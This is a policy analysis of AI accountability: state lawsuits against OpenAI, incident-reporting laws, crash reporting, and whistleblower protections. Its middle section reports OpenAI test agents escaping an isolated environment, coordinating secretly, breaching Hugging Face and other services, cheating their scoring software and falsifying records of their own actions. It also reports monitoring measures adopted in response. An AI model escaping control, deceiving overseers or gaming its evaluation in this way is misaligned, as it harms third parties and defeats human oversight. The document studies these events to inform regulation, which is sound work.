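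On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It argues that the parental controls are inadequate because families don't have to link their accounts.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o's flattery, but in one place it carelessly connects the admission to Adam Raine's conversations. OpenAI was describing the update of late April, and Adam died on April 11. Withdrawing that update probably returned users to the version Adam had used. The timing makes the admission weaker evidence in his case, but it also means the three-day fix left the more serious problem in place.

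Florida also cited two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support, according to an Associated Press story in The Journal, a Colorado newspaper.

Eight more states sued separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other companies in a second letter the previous December, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, notes that the coalition is still much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and that all but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans.

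The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI accuse it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then giving them dangerous advice. They want courts to order changes to the product as well as penalties. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It is far harder to write a clear court order for that restriction than for a default setting for teenagers.

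OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for every AI company, much as Meta had asked for rules that covered its rivals. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI could still owe penalties for those events, but to get a court to change the current product, the states will have to show that it needs fixing. None of the nine suits had produced a verdict by early December 2026.

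### Why the responses were faster

| What was disclosed | Time to first substantial response | How far did the change go? | Did anyone measure its effect? | Has it lasted? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days | Update withdrawn | Yes, OpenAI | Yes, but OpenAI kept an older GPT-4o until 2026 | No |
| Meta's chatbot rules | 15 days | Retraining, then teens' access to characters paused | No public figures | Meta described the pause as temporary | No known order |
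| Adam Raine's conversations | 34 days | Optional tool, then defaults after a year | Yes, outsiders found many failures | Yes, and stronger since August 2026 | No known order |
| Character.AI's chats with minors | About a year | Practice ended | No public figures | Yes, so far | No known order |
| Grok's sexualized images | About 3 weeks | Practice restricted | Yes, Reuters found it continued | Unclear | Partly, under UK and EU law |

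A company controls its model and can alter it overnight, which may explain some quick changes to chatbots, but control doesn't give the company a reason to make them. It helped with GPT-4o, but Meta controls Instagram's feed just as completely. In July 2022, Instagram abandoned a test of a full-screen feed within days of complaints from users, including Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner. Some chatbot problems, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation, also can't be fixed quickly.

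The evidence against a chatbot is also harder to dismiss. Instagram could blame a harmful post on the user who wrote it, but ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own product. A family with the chat logs can read what ChatGPT told their child without relying on a whistleblower.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. OpenAI has invoked it against the Raines, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case continue and treated Character.AI's app as a product for some of her claims. A company that can't count on an early dismissal has more reason to act before a trial, but uncertainty could also encourage it to wait. Legal uncertainty is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the companies' changes.

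The social media cases gave attorneys general and private lawyers a model to copy. Large payouts in those cases can't have put pressure on AI companies in 2025, because the first jury verdicts against Meta came in March 2026 and its settlement with the states came that August. The verdicts and settlement may have more influence on how OpenAI handles the current suits. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Florida sued, and would have to disclose the lawsuit to investors.

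The changes took little business away from the companies, which explains at least as much as any of these factors. Character.AI gave up a small share of its users, and Meta's AI characters were a minor product. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of safety risks from earlier in a user's conversations, it found in tests that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. By contrast, Facebook's fixes for its feed often led people to use the site less.

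ChatGPT's friendliness is a harder case, because users like it and some protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. It is also among the features that changed least for teenagers. When a tester posing as a teenager told ChatGPT that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

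## Incident reports on advanced AI systems

Anyone could see Grok's images on X, and the Raines could read their son's conversations with ChatGPT. But when an AI system misbehaves inside the company building it, outsiders may never find out. Governments have therefore begun to require incident reports, in which a company tells an authority that its system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such a rule for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed their own.

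### What the laws require

A reporting law has to define an incident and specify how serious one must be before companies have to report it. It also needs a deadline and an authority to receive the reports. Somebody must have the power to respond, because otherwise a company can report a disaster without changing its behavior.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the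 models they are built on. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts.

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm that meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, described earlier. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The text published by Counsel Stack gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

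New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Illinois law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois both shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois was also the first state to require yearly outside audits of developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

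| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Close to California's | Close to California's | "Serious incident" |
| Threshold | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Close to California's | Close to California's | Death or other serious harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches in the Commission's view |
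| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | "Without undue delay", or 5 days for cybersecurity breaches under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Power to respond | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, and power to write rules | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
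| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duty in force since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The state penalties mainly punish companies for failing to report, misleading the state or breaking their own published safety rules, not for the incident itself. In California, the agency that receives a report can't require a technical investigation or a follow-up.

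### The Hugging Face incident

The first hard test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

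Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contacted the FBI and told the public on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. It added a week later that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

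OpenAI could have known much sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out one of the company's internal services. The leaders who handled that outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, so OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the break-in followed within days.

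California did not require a report on the incident. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but the incident didn't qualify as a loss of control under SB 53 because nobody had died or been injured.

The deception category is less clear-cut, because some agents had falsified records of their own actions. But the outside investigators who read those records concluded that the agents were mostly trying to fool the software that scored their test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. State officials could reasonably disagree about whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a serious weakness in a rule that companies must apply to themselves.

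SB 53 might not have applied even with a lower threshold. It requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible was trained with that many.

OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office, though it's unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's reference to property seems to mean physical objects, and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. However, the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9. OpenAI had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

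### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. METR and Redwood Research report that three of their staff worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Around 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

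The investigation corrected an important part of OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the answers by cheating. They then worried that the scoring software would reject those answers, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

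If SB 53 had required a report, it would have been due in early August, before the investigators published their findings on August 26. The law makes corrections to an earlier report optional, so California could have been left with the wrong explanation.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it can't establish why OpenAI failed to act on the warning in May. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could answer that question without OpenAI setting the terms.

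Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators more access. But soon afterward OpenAI dismissed three researchers, including METR's technical contact for the investigation, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's changes and California's proposals

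OpenAI made expensive changes. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Some of this training had resumed by late August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. The company also moved staff to safety work and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

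OpenAI tested its current monitoring on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and had improved the monitoring using lessons from the same incident. A new kind of misbehavior might be harder to catch. It is also too early to know whether the changes will last. California could enforce them only if OpenAI wrote them into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

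No reporting law produced these changes, since California required no report and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident within two days of the alert. Hugging Face's announcement may have helped OpenAI recognize the agents as its own. But OpenAI had a strong reason to act in any case, because the agents had also taken over part of its internal research systems. Ignoring this would have put OpenAI itself at risk, whereas Facebook could leave its feed unchanged and keep earning money from it.

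In August, OpenAI also called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Like Meta's call for limits on TikTok and YouTube, the request was partly in the company's own interest, because stricter rules would also bind its competitors. But the request still made it harder for the industry to argue that the existing law was enough.

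On November 18, California released recommendations that went well beyond incident reports. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory safety standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would probably have to sign any resulting law.

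State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that an earlier bill of his, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The earlier bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed the weak monitoring. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this argument and had an interest in being proved right, but his complaint about the narrower SB 53 is hard to dispute.

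### Crash reports for automated driving

Regulators of automated driving have more power to enforce their reporting rules. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or set off an air bag. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

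The rule applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, so it has much less discretion over whether to report than an AI developer has under SB 53.

An incomplete incident report seriously harmed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

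Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm hired to investigate found that Cruise had tried to play regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The company also left it out of its written reports to NHTSA.

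On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a $500,000 criminal fine over its false reporting. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

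The fines were trivial compared with the suspension, which stopped the company from operating in its most important market. But the suspension doesn't fully explain the closure 14 months later. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and it might have given up on an expensive business anyway. The case is better evidence that a regulator can stop a dangerous product quickly than that incomplete reporting destroys companies. It also suggests that it helps to have more than one agency receive reports, as Illinois will, because one agency can notice what a company left out of its account to another.

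Tesla's case took longer. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021, after 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States, and sent them new software with stronger warnings to pay attention. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

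Four months later, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had continued to crash. It noted that drivers had to switch on part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Instagram's tools were similarly optional. The crash reports did not prompt the original investigation, which began with crashes that happened before most of the reports arrived. But they gave NHTSA more evidence, and Tesla had a reason to cooperate because NHTSA has legal power over recalls.

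### Whether reporting is enough

A reporting duty could change a company's conduct even if no authority responded, because the company would need a way to detect incidents and someone responsible for deciding whether to report them. If OpenAI had been required to report escapes from test environments, its senior staff might have heard about the May warning before the July outage. This effect is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing similar AI companies with and without such a rule. The experience with cars is discouraging, because Cruise had a legal duty to report and still left out the most important fact.

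Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so weak monitoring can delay a report indefinitely. Tesla had a similar problem. NHTSA found that the company mostly received remote data about a crash only when an air bag went off, which happens in about 18% of crashes reported to police. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months late, and Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

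OpenAI's other incidents suggest that under-reporting is already a problem in AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered that the company's agents had taken over the wiki, and that OpenAI later filed a report with the EU. The Institute for Law & AI writes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The company may have believed in good faith that the law didn't cover these incidents, which is a reason to make the law clearer.

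The institute recommends requiring a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. A company can observe both kinds of event. The institute also wants developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents and to report near misses. It would let the state demand records and testimony.

With a lower threshold, an agency could receive thousands of near-miss reports and overlook the important ones, because models often break small rules in tests. Leaving the details for later is also risky. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A short list of observable events would be a sensible start, especially if the agency could add to it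 without waiting for a new law.

The states also have to decide who sees the reports. California's SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only a yearly summary without company names. Confidentiality can encourage honesty and keep attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. It has worked in American aviation, where pilots can confidentially report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. But NASA's system is for individuals who fear punishment, and airlines still face a regulator that can ground their planes.

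NHTSA publishes its crash reports, so journalists and researchers can look for patterns. But the data has large gaps. Tesla has had NHTSA withhold many of its crash descriptions as confidential business information. The reports also don't show how far each company's cars drove, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road.

Confidential reporting is easier to justify if the authority reading the reports can act on them. California's current law keeps reports confidential, but the agency that receives them has little power to respond, so neither the agency nor the public can put much pressure on the company. The public learned about the Hugging Face incident because the victim detected it and both companies chose to disclose it.

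There is still a good case for gathering evidence before writing detailed rules. Singer and colleagues, in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in measures that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Evidence from a law like SB 53 would help lawmakers write better rules later. A detailed safety standard written in 2024, for example, might well not have covered hundreds of agents secretly cooperating during a test.

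But the approach works only if the evidence reaches the government, and SB 53 did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. Singer and colleagues accept that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

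NHTSA has shown that a regulator can collect evidence and hold enforcement powers at the same time. Uncertainty about AI is a good reason to delay detailed technical standards, but a much weaker reason to deny the state the power to investigate an incident or stop a dangerous test, since officials would use those powers only when something had gone wrong or was about to.

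## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

An incident report depends on a company noticing a problem and deciding to tell the government. Staff often notice first, as one OpenAI team did weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Managers should have passed that team's warning up. Whistleblower channels are for cases where managers fail to pass a warning up, or where staff fear punishment for giving one.

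### Where an employee can take a warning

An employee who is worried about an AI system can tell someone inside the company, a public authority, an outside evaluator such as METR, or the public. The employee's legal protection varies greatly depending on whom they tell.

| Channel | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Varies by state and subject. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud | Protects reports of breaches of many EU laws. Employers with 50 or more workers must have a channel |
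| Public authority | Strongest for suspected lawbreaking. The SEC can also pay rewards | Protects reports of the same breaches, even if the employee skips the internal channel |
| Outside evaluator | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| The public | Little protection for private employees | Protects disclosure if an authority fails to act in time, or in some urgent cases |

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees only if they reasonably believed that their employer was breaking a rule. Attaullah Baig's first suit against Meta failed on this point. An AI engineer who thinks her company's next model has a 5% chance of escaping human control would have no violation to report if no law forbids training such a model. She could argue that the company misled its investors about safety, but she would then have to prove a securities case to get protection for her safety warning.

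Some laws are broader. New York, for example, protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. A 5% chance that a future model will cause a disaster might still not be specific enough.

The European Union partly avoids the problem. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials send questions back. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing her for it.

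### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest success for AI whistleblowers so far concerned employment contracts. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

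Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. On May 22, Vox published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Not reading every clause is a weak excuse for a chief executive when the clause is this important. By May 23, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

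OpenAI took six days to do this, partly because it only had to send some letters and change a form. It didn't have to alter a model or give up any revenue. The threat may also have been hard to enforce in court, since an SEC rule forbids agreements that discourage people from reporting to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged such reports.

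The leak also reached the people OpenAI most needed to keep. Every current employee with equity could expect to face the same choice on leaving, and rival companies were eager to hire them. This gave them leverage over OpenAI similar to what Google's engineers had over Project Maven.

Altman said OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month, so the leak may not have caused the whole change. But it is very probably why OpenAI wrote to people who had already signed. Those letters make the change harder to reverse than most voluntary ones, because a former employee could use a written release as a defense if OpenAI tried to enforce the old terms.

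### What "Right to Warn" asked for

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

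They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use people's equity to punish such criticism.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Staff could also raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

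OpenAI had largely conceded the letter's first request before the letter appeared. On the second, it pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and, in October 2024, published its internal policy on raising concerns. A hotline run by the company is weaker than what the letter requested, because the signatories wanted an independent organization to receive the warnings too. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and promised that no agreement with departing employees would prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly.

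None of the leading companies publicly accepted all four principles in the months that followed. The fourth was the hardest to get companies to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then release confidential material. A company could reasonably worry that employees would be mistaken or would publish something dangerous. But without the fourth principle, a company that ignores a warning can also punish the person who makes it public.

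### Laws written for AI staff

California's SB 53 gave some employees part of what the letter had asked for. It protects them when they warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters more because it can cover legal activities.

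The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous warnings. They must send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report the warnings and the company's responses to senior officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

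SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming in a model she built may not qualify, even if she knows more about it than the safety team. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

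The best reply to this criticism is that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to an authority or a manager. The narrow definition therefore matters mainly when the danger breaks no law, but this was the gap the Right to Warn signatories most wanted to close.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would close more of the gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer couldn't make them waive these rights in a contract. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press story from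 October, still described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some of the most widely heard warnings from inside the industry did not go through these protected channels. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he believed that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to his decision.

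His posts drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who led alignment work at Anthropic, publicly backed him within hours. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than their builders. Because Hubinger still worked there, his warning was harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance.

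Lawmakers responded almost immediately, and some called for new rules, as Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported on September 10. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," a House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The News International also linked the resignation to a bill backed by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk.

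A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, mainly about the Hugging Face attack. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, and suggested that developers should pay for damage their systems cause (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the attack, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit meritless. The attack is enough to explain both the hearing and the suit, without Coxon's resignation.

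On October 5, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. He also said the companies had a startup's habit of breaking things and fixing them later, which "works for a photo sharing app."

Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo as two other former insiders due to testify. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, told the council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. Dwyer would not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, saying that even 1% would be unacceptable. Like Meta's 2021 answers to Congress, this testimony could help a future plaintiff if OpenAI's conduct doesn't match it.

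At first, the companies mostly made statements. Within days of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, ABC News reports. Late that month, President Trump signed an agreement with the industry that set out voluntary steps and largely left companies to police themselves. Even the executives' statements are hard to attribute to Coxon alone. More than a thousand staff at top AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown, and what OpenAI's agents had done gave people another reason to take such warnings seriously.

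Coxon's warning was also harder for a company to act on than the Siri contractor's. Apple could respond by stopping one practice, but slowing the development of AI would be expensive, and no company wants to do it while its rivals continue. A forecast of extinction can draw attention to a subject, but an authority needs a particular act or omission to investigate.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

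Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, and on October 8 the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leaders.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called these a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not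 terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what models do.

Each researcher described a different explanation for the dismissal:

- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sending it out.
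- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. It gave him no examples. Talking to METR was his job, he said in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang, who had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, wrote that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterward.

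Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, and feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. According to the letter, colleagues had become less willing to speak openly. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

Much of this is undisputed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, citing the handling of information. It had invited METR in, and Korbak's duties included dealing with METR. OpenAI said the problem went beyond the outside evaluator, which implies that contact with the evaluator was at least part of it. Wang doesn't deny having had access to the mailbox. The dispute is over whether the three broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for the same thing.

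Fairly ordinary records could settle most of this. Comparing the messages to METR with its agreement with OpenAI would show whether Korbak shared anything he shouldn't have. Login records would show whether Wang opened the mailbox after she stopped needing it. Knowing when the investigation began, who requested it, and how OpenAI treated other employees who had committed similar breaches would help establish the motive. METR could clear up part of this but declined to comment to NPR.

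The public evidence doesn't prove either side's case, and the right answer may be different for each of the three. Wang's case involves a specific act that records could confirm. OpenAI's explanation of Korbak's dismissal is the least persuasive so far, because the company made him responsible for talking to METR and hasn't publicly explained what he did wrong. OpenAI may have a good reason not to publish confidential details, but it could show them to a neutral investigator.

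OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent its board a memo criticizing its security. He said the company told him it was firing him for sharing a document with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his concerns. The two disputes could mean that OpenAI punishes critics, or that it enforces strict confidentiality rules on people whose work requires them to consult outsiders. Either would make safety staff more cautious about whom they talk to.

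SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is entirely correct. They probably count as covered employees, given their jobs, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. They would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk.

### Which designs lead to action

More internal reports can be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied records from a large provider of company hotlines. Firms whose employees used the hotlines more later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent these problems, because well-managed companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding legal trouble. Even so, an AI company that receives almost no reports can't conclude that its staff have no concerns.

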